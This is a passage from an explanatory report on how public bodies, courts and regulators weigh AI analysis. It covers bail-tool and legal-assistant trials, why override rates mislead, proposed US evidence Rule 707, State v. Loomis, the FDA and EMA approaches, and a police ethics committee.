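| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |
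| Agreement with the tool | 70% | 76% |

The judge agreed with about three quarters of the tool's recommendations after seeing them, but made the same choice as the tool in 70% of cases without seeing them. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The county could not have measured this effect by recording only how often the judge followed the tool. The judge rejected about 24% of the recommendations shown. The Good Men Project's news report on the trial gives 30%, which matches the hearings in which the judge had not seen the recommendation.

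The researchers could not directly measure whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose it produces two groups of 1,000 people, with about the same number in each who would offend if released on a signature bond. Without the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 150 offend. With it, the judge gives them to 740, of whom 140 offend. In both groups, 600 people received a signature bond and did not offend, so the number who had to post cash bail but would not have offended on a signature bond must also be about the same. The judge therefore made about ten fewer mistakes with the tool, even though nobody knows how many people had to post cash bail unnecessarily.

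In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes, and the judge wasn't clearly good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, but the researchers could use the data to estimate limits on how well it would have done. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, without clearly reducing the number of people who offended after release. For missed court dates, the judge alone was better if an unnecessary cash bail decision is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the tool. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when they gave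 it the tool's inputs. It is far behind current models, so this result is mostly of historical interest.

The judge in the trial was right to give the advice little weight, because it was worse than the judge's own decisions. The researchers looked for cases in which showing the recommendation would help, and found them only among people with high scores on all three risks. Showing it only in those cases would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point.

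The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Some of the tool's harshness may come from the county's formula rather than the scores, because the formula reflects how much risk the county will tolerate. A county that set a higher threshold might get better advice from the same scores. The version Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 reaches the same conclusions and also uses interim data. All the hearings involved a single judge, so the trial is strong evidence about that judge but much weaker evidence about others.

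### Why a reviewer can make results worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI when the AI was better. It also tended to fall short in decision-making tasks, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content, such as writing. Most of the experiments used AI systems that are now out of date, but the pattern has a simple explanation that still applies.

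Suppose that a share $p$ of AI outputs is wrong, that a reviewer corrects a share $d$ of the wrong ones, and that the reviewer replaces a share $s$ of the right ones with a mistake. Review improves accuracy only if

$$p \times d > (1-p) \times s$$

If an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors improves decisions overall as long as they spoil less than 12.5% of its correct outputs. That limit falls to about 2.6% if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and to about 0.5% if it is wrong in 1%. A reviewer whose habits stay the same can therefore go from improving decisions to making them worse when a supplier releases a better model.

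The right comparison depends on what a public body wants to know. If the law requires an official to decide, the body needs to know whether the AI helps, so it should compare officials' decisions with and without it. On average in these experiments, the AI did help. If the body wants to know whether the official works as a safeguard, it has to compare the official's decisions with those of the AI alone. A body could truthfully report that its staff make fewer errors since it introduced an AI system, even if they are harming clients by overruling it.

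### A trial with a language model

In the most informative recent experiment, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, the largest trial court in the United States (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule against them by default. The court reviews up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt collection cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

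The existing human process was not very accurate. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for firms that buy unpaid debts. In 4% of them, the court should have refused outright, in 10% it should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have made the firm correct its paperwork first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court refused none, though six had defects serious enough for refusal.

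The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025. For each requirement, it finds relevant pages, extracts quotations, checks that they appear in the file, and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with links to those quotations. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes each. Students with the assistant gave correct answers about 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement.

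The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the seven requirements. The average covers all seven.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
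| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Students with the assistant did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that the students improved on the AI's work, though it is good evidence that the assistant helped them do better.

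Worledge and colleagues found some over-reliance, meaning that students accepted a wrong AI recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. Students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but their overall error rate suggests a fair amount of under-reliance too. The AI was wrong on about 7.3% of answers. Correcting more than half of these would have left less than 3.7 percentage points of error, but the students' actual error rate was about 6.3%. The remaining errors, at least 2.6 percentage points, must have come from answers that the AI got right and the students got wrong. By this rough calculation, these errors offset much of what the students gained by correcting the AI.

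Accuracy also understates the gain on the last requirement in the table. It rose only from 90% to 91%, but students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the firm had asked for too much, while unaided students caught 11. Students with the assistant also wrongly rejected a few more valid requests, but the extra caught cases probably matter more to someone about to lose part of their wages. The other counts of defects are too small to support strong conclusions. For example, unaided students caught 73% of the requests that should have been refused outright and students with the assistant caught 82%, a difference of one case out of 11.

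The researchers also swapped defendants' names for ones that readers would associate with a different race or gender, and the AI's accuracy hardly changed. This tested only the AI, so it does not rule out selective adherence by the students.

The participants were students, not court staff, and they had more time and an explicit checklist. Students without the assistant caught defects far more often than the court had, so the assistant might help court staff more than it helped the students. But it might help them less if staff who have four minutes stop opening the quotations.

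Green's argument that checking an algorithm is harder than doing the task oneself doesn't fit this trial well. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but a student can click on a quotation and see the date of the last payment. The largest gains came from requirements where finding a fact meant a slow search through many pages, but checking it once found was quick. *Trusting the Tool* reports the same pattern in earlier research, where explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone.

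Other legal experiments have had similar results. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 study of 206 law students in which AI highlighting of the important passages in legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. This gives reason to doubt the usefulness of the Home Office's asylum summaries, which don't link to the interview transcript. Adding links would help less with omissions, because a link leads only to what the AI found.

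One trial with law students is thin support for claims about officials in general. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that knowledge of how people interact with language models lags behind the models' adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. So far, the evidence suggests that reviewers can give AI analysis roughly the right weight when they can easily check it against a source, but there is much less reason to trust them to do so otherwise.

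### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Public bodies often cite the rate at which officials reject an AI's recommendations as a sign of whether oversight works. Green notes that European and British data protection authorities have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The worry is reasonable, but the rejection rate can't establish whether oversight works.

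Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An official who never overrides it leaves 50 errors. A second official overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones and leaves none. A third also overrides 50, but only five of those were wrong, so 45 of the original errors remain and the official adds 45 new ones, for a total of 90. The second and third officials have the same override rate, 5%, but the third leaves more errors than the first, even if the third worked hard and the first never looked at a file.

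A low override rate may therefore mean that the AI is accurate and the official is careful, or that the official approves everything. A high rate is no more informative on its own. The Dane County judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations after seeing them, but the decisions did not improve. A manager who responded to a low rate by setting a target for overrides would probably get more officials like the third one.

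Language models make the rate harder even to define because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out, their outputs can be partly correct or subjective. An official who changes two sentences in a ten-page draft has neither accepted nor rejected it, and those sentences might be trivial or might contain the draft's main point.

The useful numbers are $d$, the share of wrong outputs that officials correct, and $s$, the share of right outputs that they spoil. To estimate them, a body has to establish the right answer in a sample of cases, including ones in which the official agreed with the AI. Worledge and colleagues had three trained assistants assess each case independently and took the majority view as the right answer. Each assistant needed about 14 minutes per case, which is too slow for 30,000 cases but feasible for 200. A body should also calculate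 both shares separately for different groups of people, since the overall average would hide selective adherence.

### What helps reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has the most experimental support. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* cite studies in which this reduced over-reliance. However, people may defend the answer they have already given, and could then rely on the AI too little. The method also removes most of the time saved, because an official who has to find the date of the last payment unaided gains little from an assistant that finds it too. A public body could reserve the method for decisions with severe consequences and a random sample of the rest. Using it on the sample would also show how much weight officials give the AI.

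Written reasons are common, but the evidence that they work is weaker. Allegheny County requires staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and Green lists this among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Such a rule may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement easier for a busy official, as the Home Office's rule for IPIC does. If the main risk is over-reliance, the rule puts the extra work on the wrong choice. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances as well would balance the incentives with little extra work, but officials would have to write them without a language model.

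Seeded errors are wrong outputs that a body plants on purpose to see whether reviewers notice them. The body knows the right answer in advance, so it can measure $d$ directly, but there is little evidence on how well seeded errors work with officials who review AI analysis. A small test would also give imprecise results. If an office plants 20 errors and its staff catch 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A test that included only invented dates of birth, and no omissions, would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. The office would have to correct every planted error before the decision took effect, including those that staff missed.

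Override rates are still useful as a warning that something has changed, such as when officials reject 12% of recommendations one month and 3% the next. The supplier may have improved the model, or a new target for clearing cases may have left staff with no time to read the files. Finding out which requires checking the cases themselves.

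## When do courts and regulators accept AI analysis as evidence?

Courts and regulators often receive AI analysis from someone who wants them to believe it, such as a prosecutor with a facial recognition match or a drug company with a model that predicts side effects. A court usually examines the particular output in each case. A regulator can also approve a tool in advance for a stated context of use, meaning the specific question and setting in which the tool was tested, and then accept its results in any submission that stays within that context.

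Courts and regulators both assess AI analysis before accepting it as evidence. A judge can ask whether a tool suits the facts of a case, but most judges are not specialists, and weak evidence may go unchallenged if the other side can't afford an expert. A regulator's scientists can study a tool for months, but their approval is useful only while the tool and the cases it is used on stay similar to those they studied.

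### Rule 702 and its gap

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that offers an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's four requirements. For example, a prosecutor would have to show this for an expert who used facial recognition software to identify a robber from security footage.

1. The testimony must help the judge or jury, for instance because they couldn't make the comparison as well themselves.
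2. It must rest on sufficient facts or data. A few blurred frames might not be enough.
3. It must come from reliable principles and methods, so the software has to work well on this kind of image.
4. It must apply those principles and methods reliably to the case. An expert who ran good software with the wrong settings would fail here.

These are tests of admissibility. If the testimony passes, the jury decides how much weight to give it. Many courts used to treat the requirements themselves as questions of weight, which let doubtful testimony reach the jury. A 2023 amendment made the standard of proof explicit.

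The rule clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it is much less clear what happens when AI output is presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the federal rules, has studied the problem for three years. Its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, describes two ways this could happen (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A police officer who only "pressed the button" might report a facial recognition match without knowing how the system works. Or a party might submit the output with a certificate under Rule 902(13) in place of a live witness.

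The certificate shows only that the output is authentic, meaning that it came from the system, and an authentic output can still be wrong. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party offers evidence that a process produces an accurate result, but the standard of proof is lower than under Rule 702. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the committee does not intend courts to use Rule 901(b)(9) for AI evidence, though it would still apply to devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

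The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). No rule of evidence would clearly forbid a police officer or a victim from telling the jury that ChatGPT had named the defendant as the culprit. A judge could probably still exclude this testimony as unfairly prejudicial, but would have to use a general power that includes no guidance on how to test an AI system.

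### Proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. As quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the rule would have applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence coming from a witness. The court could have admitted the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", according to a summary by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

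Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, pointed out that the term literally covers an ordinary computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording would exclude a printed email but include a program's finding that two voices belong to the same person.

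The Washington Legal Foundation also argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that explains how to get AI output admitted without an expert could encourage parties to try. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, but both claims can be true, because a new rule could make such evidence more common and also more reliable.

A third dispute was whether to borrow Rule 702's wording at all. At a January 2026 hearing, one witness objected that judges would have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts its proposals, worried by contrast that if an AI rule also applied when an expert testified, a court would have to test the AI under one rule and the expert under another.

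The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases, and disagreed with commenters who thought there was no problem to solve yet. A lack of published rulings is weak evidence that this practice is rare, because a judge has nothing to rule on if a defence lawyer doesn't object. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the proposal, saying that AI outputs often function like expert testimony.

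In May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that answered several of these objections.

| | August 2025 proposal | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
| Requirements | The four in Rule 702, by reference | The same four, written out |
| How to prove them | Not specified | Ordinarily through an expert; by other proof in exceptional circumstances |
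| Notice to the other side | Not required | Reasonable notice, with a fair chance to respond |
| Exception | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

The redraft would use a 2020 statute's definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That would exclude a printed email but might include a spreadsheet that forecasts lost profits, so it only partly solves the problem of breadth.

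The committee did not put the redraft forward. It agreed that the changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment, and chose to have technology experts examine the redraft first. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

The experts appeared before the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". It describes the committee as apparently split and reports no decision. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* shows that the symposium's agenda included whether the rule is necessary. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary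 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

One possible reason for the split, according to Baker Botts, is that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, meaning a fabricated recording or image. The committee is considering a separate rule for deepfakes. The survey is of little use in assessing Rule 707, which concerns genuine outputs that may be wrong.

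Bellin would fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The rule generally stops witnesses from reporting what another person told them. With the extension, a witness could not simply repeat ChatGPT's conclusion, but the output could still be admitted under one of the rule's many exceptions. Furman's report treats hearsay as a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

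That is a good reason to exclude the output, as Bellin's approach would by default, but not to leave it unregulated. The difficulty is with the hearsay exceptions. The exception for statements with strong guarantees of trustworthiness could work for AI, although a judge applying it would have to ask much the same questions about testing as under Rule 707. The exception for remarks made in the excitement of a startling event rests on a theory about people and has no obvious application to software.

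### Can validation tests replace an expert?

Some commenters wanted to require an expert every time. Others replied that good tests can show that a system is reliable, and that future systems might validate themselves. Under the redraft, an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court could rely on other proof, such as "convincing validation tests" and objective studies showing a low error rate.

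Under the draft note that accompanies the rule, a court should usually examine whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce the output. It would also examine whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side has access to it and enough information about how it works.

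The best argument for relying on tests is that an expert's explanation may add very little. Nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gave a particular answer, and a confident witness might make the network seem better understood than it is. A study that compares thousands of outputs with known answers measures how often the network is right, which is what the court most needs to know. The draft note partly accepts this argument. Under the note, courts should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, but a party can overcome that objection if an expert shows how developers trained the system and validation studies establish a low error rate.

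The best argument for an expert is that an accurate, low error rate can still mislead. Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches two different people in one of every 100,000 comparisons, and the police run a robber's image against a million photographs. About ten innocent people will match, so even if the robber is in the database and also matches, about ten of the eleven matches are wrong. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the software errs once in 100,000 comparisons, but the jury could easily conclude that the defendant is almost certainly guilty.

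An expert on either side or a well-informed judge could point this out, but the judge would have to notice that the study tested one comparison at a time, whereas the police ran a million. The court also has to know whether the supplier has updated the system since the study, and whether the supplier published every test or only the favourable ones.

A test sample can also be too small to reveal a system's errors. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of making no errors in 300 tests.

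Requiring an expert to support AI evidence protects defendants who can't afford to investigate the prosecution's software, but it would also add costs for a tenant who wants to use an AI translation or damage estimate against a large landlord. Relying on published tests would be cheaper for both, although the opposing side would still need someone who can read them critically.

The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert seems right for most current AI evidence, because the hard part is often judging whether a test of the system fits the case. The argument for an exception is strongest when independent researchers have tested the same version on the same kind of question and the output needs little interpretation. The redraft doesn't define "exceptional circumstances", so judges would probably apply the term inconsistently.

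### Ontario and England

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's attorney general proposals that would make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Judges would keep their discretion to assess reliability. The article's author supports the proposals and sat on the subcommittee that drafted them. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during the consultation that courts could apply existing rules to AI.

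The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, recommended in its final report of 29 October 2026 that expert witnesses declare any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of their reports and give enough information for others to scrutinise it. Witnesses of fact would have to certify that AI did not generate or influence their statements, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The distinction makes sense because an expert's conclusion can be sound whichever tool helped to produce it, while a witness's account is valuable because it comes from the witness's own memory.

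Disclosure gives the other side material to test, but someone still has to test it. A litigant without a lawyer may receive a full list of prompts and not know which ones matter. Disclosure also depends on experts recognising that AI influenced their conclusions, which is harder than remembering that they used it.

### *State v. Loomis*

Evidence rules control what a jury hears at trial, but they generally don't apply at sentencing. US agencies can also consider much evidence that a trial court would exclude. In these settings, the law needs another way to control how much weight AI analysis gets, and *State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known attempt to provide one.

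Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two offences after police connected him to a car used in a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored high on all its risk scales, and the judge mentioned the high risk when sentencing him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept the method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy, and because the score described groups of people, when he had a right to an individual sentence. He also objected that the tool took his sex into account.

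The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the challenge but limited how judges may use the score. Judges can't use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

The court required any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score to include a written warning. The warning had to state that the company refuses to disclose how it calculates scores, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether they overstate the risk posed by minority offenders. It also had to state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers made it for decisions such as treatment and supervision, not sentencing.

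These are good reasons for caution, but a judge can't work out from them how much weight to give the score. The right weight depends on how often the score is wrong compared with how often the judge is, and the warning includes neither error rate. After reading the warning, one judge might ignore the score, while another might feel free to rely on it because the formalities are complete.

Checking whether a judge has obeyed is also very hard, because a higher court has little evidence beyond the judge's own account. When Loomis asked for a new sentence, the trial judge said that he had used the score to corroborate his own view and would have imposed the same sentence without it. Requiring independent reasons doesn't solve this problem, since a judge who reaches a sentence partly because of the score can usually justify that sentence from the defendant's record.

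Researchers can check the rule across many cases, though. COMPAS groups its scores into low, medium and high risk. If defendants just above the line for "high" receive clearly longer sentences than similar defendants just below it, the label is influencing sentences. A court could also withhold scores at random, as in the Dane County bail trial. It could test the warning by including it in only half of the reports. Wisconsin requires the warning every time, so another state would have to run that experiment.

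Neither design can identify the individuals affected. If scores lengthened 60 of 1,000 sentences, a study might detect the increase, but nobody would know which 60 people served the extra time. So an average result could persuade a state to change its rule without giving any of those 60 people a strong appeal.

The proposed note to Rule 707 has the same weakness. It suggests that judges tell jurors that AI evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Jurors deliberate in private, and Rule 606(b) generally prevents them from testifying about their discussions to challenge a verdict. Experiments with mock juries could show whether such an instruction tends to work, but defendants would almost never learn whether it worked in their own trials.

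### The FDA's credibility framework

Regulators can ask for testing before they see a result, which avoids some of these problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, proposed a method in draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would take seven steps:

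1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model does and what other evidence will count.
3. Assess the risk that the model poses in that context.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and explain any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

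The third step, assessing the model's risk, determines how much proof the company needs. Risk depends on the consequence of a wrong decision and on the model's influence, which is how much its output contributes compared with other evidence. The FDA would therefore demand more testing when the model has more influence or a wrong decision would have worse consequences. Influence is close to what weight means for any AI analysis.

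One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, everyone stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk, so they can go home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone would determine where each person is monitored. The consequences of an error are also serious, because someone could have the reaction far from treatment. The company would need strong evidence, including tests on data not used to develop the model.

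Suppose, with fictional numbers, that 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and the model correctly identifies 90% of them. The other five would go home. If the company thinks that is too many, the draft allows it to collect more data, add safeguards, change the model or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. For example, the company could keep in hospital anyone who has an abnormal blood test after taking the drug. If that test catches 80% of dangerous cases, including 80% of those the model misses, only one of the five would go home.

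The assumption about the blood test matters a great deal because, if the five people the model missed also tend to have normal blood tests, the second check will do little for them. A human reviewer who repeats an AI's errors adds little for the same reason.

This method deals with weight more directly than *Loomis* does, because the company describes the model's role in advance and the FDA can compare that description with the trial's written procedures. But a company can make a model look less influential by adding a doctor who reviews each prediction, so the FDA would have to ask how many of the model's errors doctors corrected in a test.

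The draft sets no general pass mark. That is sensible for a framework that covers uses from patient monitoring to factory inspections, but it makes the outcome depend on discussions between the company and the FDA. The draft encourages companies to start these discussions early, before they spend money on a test that the FDA considers too weak.

### The approval of AIM-NASH

In March 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, approved an AI tool for repeated use in drug trials. AIM-NASH, developed by the American company PathAI, helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. It was the first AI-based method to receive a positive qualification opinion from the agency's human medicines committee. Drug companies can use the tool without proving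 its validity again for each trial, provided they stay within the approved context.

AIM-NASH is meant to reduce disagreement between pathologists, who often score the same tissue differently when trials compare biopsies taken before and after treatment. To address this, trials commonly have three pathologists read each sample and agree on a result. The European Medicines Agency concluded that AIM-NASH readings verified by a single expert pathologist were reliable and varied less than these consensus readings. The developers had trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who examined over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

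A validation study by Pulaski and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* compared pathologists who used the AI tool with pathologists who worked alone. Those with the tool scored inflammation and damaged, swollen liver cells more accurately. For fat and scarring, the study established only that they were not meaningfully less accurate. This is good evidence for pathologists using the tool, which is the use the EMA approved, but it doesn't show that the tool could work alone.

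Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of experts, because there is no independent way to learn the true score. The tool could therefore repeat a mistake that most pathologists make. This may matter less in a randomised trial, because an error that adds 0.3 points to every score cancels out when researchers compare treated and untreated patients. The error wouldn't cancel out if the drug changed the tissue in a way that the tool misread. The trial could also wrongly accept or reject patients whose scores are near the entry threshold.

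The context of use limits the approval to clinical trials, so a hospital can't cite it as evidence that the tool can diagnose patients. It also requires a pathologist to verify the output, and it applies to a "locked" model, whose behaviour stays fixed. The EMA encourages improvements, but significant changes need a new assessment. This protects against updates that make the evidence out of date, but it also delays updates that would make the tool better. The FDA qualified the tool for use in MASH trials in December 2025.

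Approval of a tool can shorten the examination of a particular output but not replace it. A court hearing a dispute about a single biopsy, for example, could use the EMA's work but would still have to ask whether the laboratory had used the same version of the tool in the same way.

### NICE and AI in evidence submissions

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. Its August 2024 position statement covers companies and others that use AI to prepare evidence for it, for example by using a language model to search for published trials or machine learning to estimate a treatment's effect from patient records. NICE has chosen not to approve individual tools.

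NICE expects AI to add to human involvement, not replace it. Organisations should use it only where it has clear value, and they remain responsible for what they submit. They must declare the use of AI, justify the method and report how people were involved. NICE also encourages them to discuss their plans with it beforehand.

This is closer to a court's approach than to the EMA's, because companies have to justify their use of AI in each submission. It suits a body that receives many different kinds of analysis, few of which would justify a full qualification procedure. But NICE's committees can't learn from a declaration, however clear, what the AI left out. If a model finds 38 of 40 relevant trials and the two it misses are large ones in which the drug failed, the treatment could look much more effective than it is. NICE would need to see how the company tested its search, for instance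 by checking whether the model found a set of trials that experts had already identified.

### When the regulator's own staff use AI

The FDA also uses AI itself. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, a language model tool for staff, including the scientists who review drug applications. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, speed up reviews of trial plans and help identify factories to inspect. It also said the tool ran in a secure environment and did not learn from data that companies submitted.

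Those assurances mainly concern confidentiality. The launch announcement included no error rates and didn't define a context of use for each task. In July 2025, CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent research. Agency leaders replied that staff didn't have to use Elsa, and the FDA's head of AI acknowledged that it could make things up, like other language models.

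The FDA is therefore asking companies for a kind of evidence that it did not publish about its own tool. Some difference is reasonable, because a company gains a great deal from having its drug approved and so has a motive to choose a favorable test. An FDA reviewer has no such motive and can check the original application. But the reviewer's lack of that motive doesn't reduce the model's error rate, and a busy reviewer may not check the application.

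The draft framework doesn't close this gap, because it applies to what companies submit. It also excludes AI that only makes their work more efficient, such as a tool that helps to write an application, as long as the AI doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of results. The White House memorandum on federal AI applies to the FDA's internal tools, but an official could easily exempt a summary from its strict safeguards by concluding that the summary is not a principal basis for a decision.

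Applying the seven steps to Elsa would mean treating each task separately. Comparing two drug labels carries little risk if a reviewer can see both and check the differences in a minute. Choosing factories to inspect is riskier, because a factory ranked too low may not get the inspection that would expose the mistake. Summaries of side effects need their own test. If 20 of 2,000 reports describe serious liver damage and a summary misses half of them, a reviewer might see ten scattered cases and overlook a pattern worth investigating. As with Consult, staff could check for omissions by reading a random sample of the original reports before they read the summary.

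## How should a body that sets the weight of AI analysis be designed?

The FDA can reject a company's model for lack of evidence, but under the White House memorandum the agency decides whether Elsa is good enough for its own staff. A review body could make that judgement more independently. Such a body examines AI systems or their outputs and sets the conditions under which officials may rely on them, which can include how much weight an output gets.

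Whoever sets up such a body must decide what it examines, who sits on it, who appoints and pays them, what evidence it requires, whether its rulings bind, what triggers a new review, what it publishes and how people can appeal. Much of the writing on these choices consists of untested proposals, so this section starts with a body that has operated for several years.

### The West Midlands committee

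West Midlands Police, which covers about 2.9 million people in and around Birmingham, has a Data Analytics Lab that builds tools for tasks such as forecasting who will reoffend. In 2019 the region's police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force, created the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee to review the lab's projects. The committee gives the commissioner and the chief constable independent advice on ethical issues arising from the lab's work, according to its *Terms of Reference* (2019).

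The committee includes academics, lay members and police representatives. It can recommend approving a project, approving it with minor or major changes, or rejecting it. It can also ask for more information or, once a tool is in use, advise on whether changes are needed. But it has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable decides which tools the force uses.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on the committee's papers and interviews with 26 people, including ten committee members and six people from the lab and the police. Oswald chairs the committee and another of the researchers sits on it, so their favourable findings call for some caution and their criticisms are probably more reliable.

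The committee did change some projects. One national project aimed to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. Its developers put the reliability of a prediction at 54%, which committee members repeatedly said was too low. A coding error then turned out to have inflated even this figure, and the police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections. The lab also changed a model that forecasts serious reoffending, removing the records of stop-and-searches in which officers had found nothing. A police interviewee said this did not make the model less accurate.

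Another police interviewee complained that finished tools went unused while staff waited for permission that the committee had no power to give or refuse. The committee's advice seems to have had more weight in practice than its formal status suggests.

No public document systematically records whether the police followed that advice, so nobody can calculate how often they did. Some disputes also remained unresolved. One member recalled advising that the reoffending model should use data only about people the police had charged. In 2022 an internal police evaluation recommended adding data about suspects, and the two sides were still discussing this in June 2024.

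The same model shows how a committee can miss a technical problem. Between September 2021 and April 2022, its overall accuracy was 92%, but only 38% of the people it classed as likely to commit high-harm crime belonged in that class. That second figure had fallen since the first tests, but the minutes don't mention this. They aren't a full transcript, so someone may have raised it. Offender managers reportedly made little use of the forecasts, which may have limited the harm.

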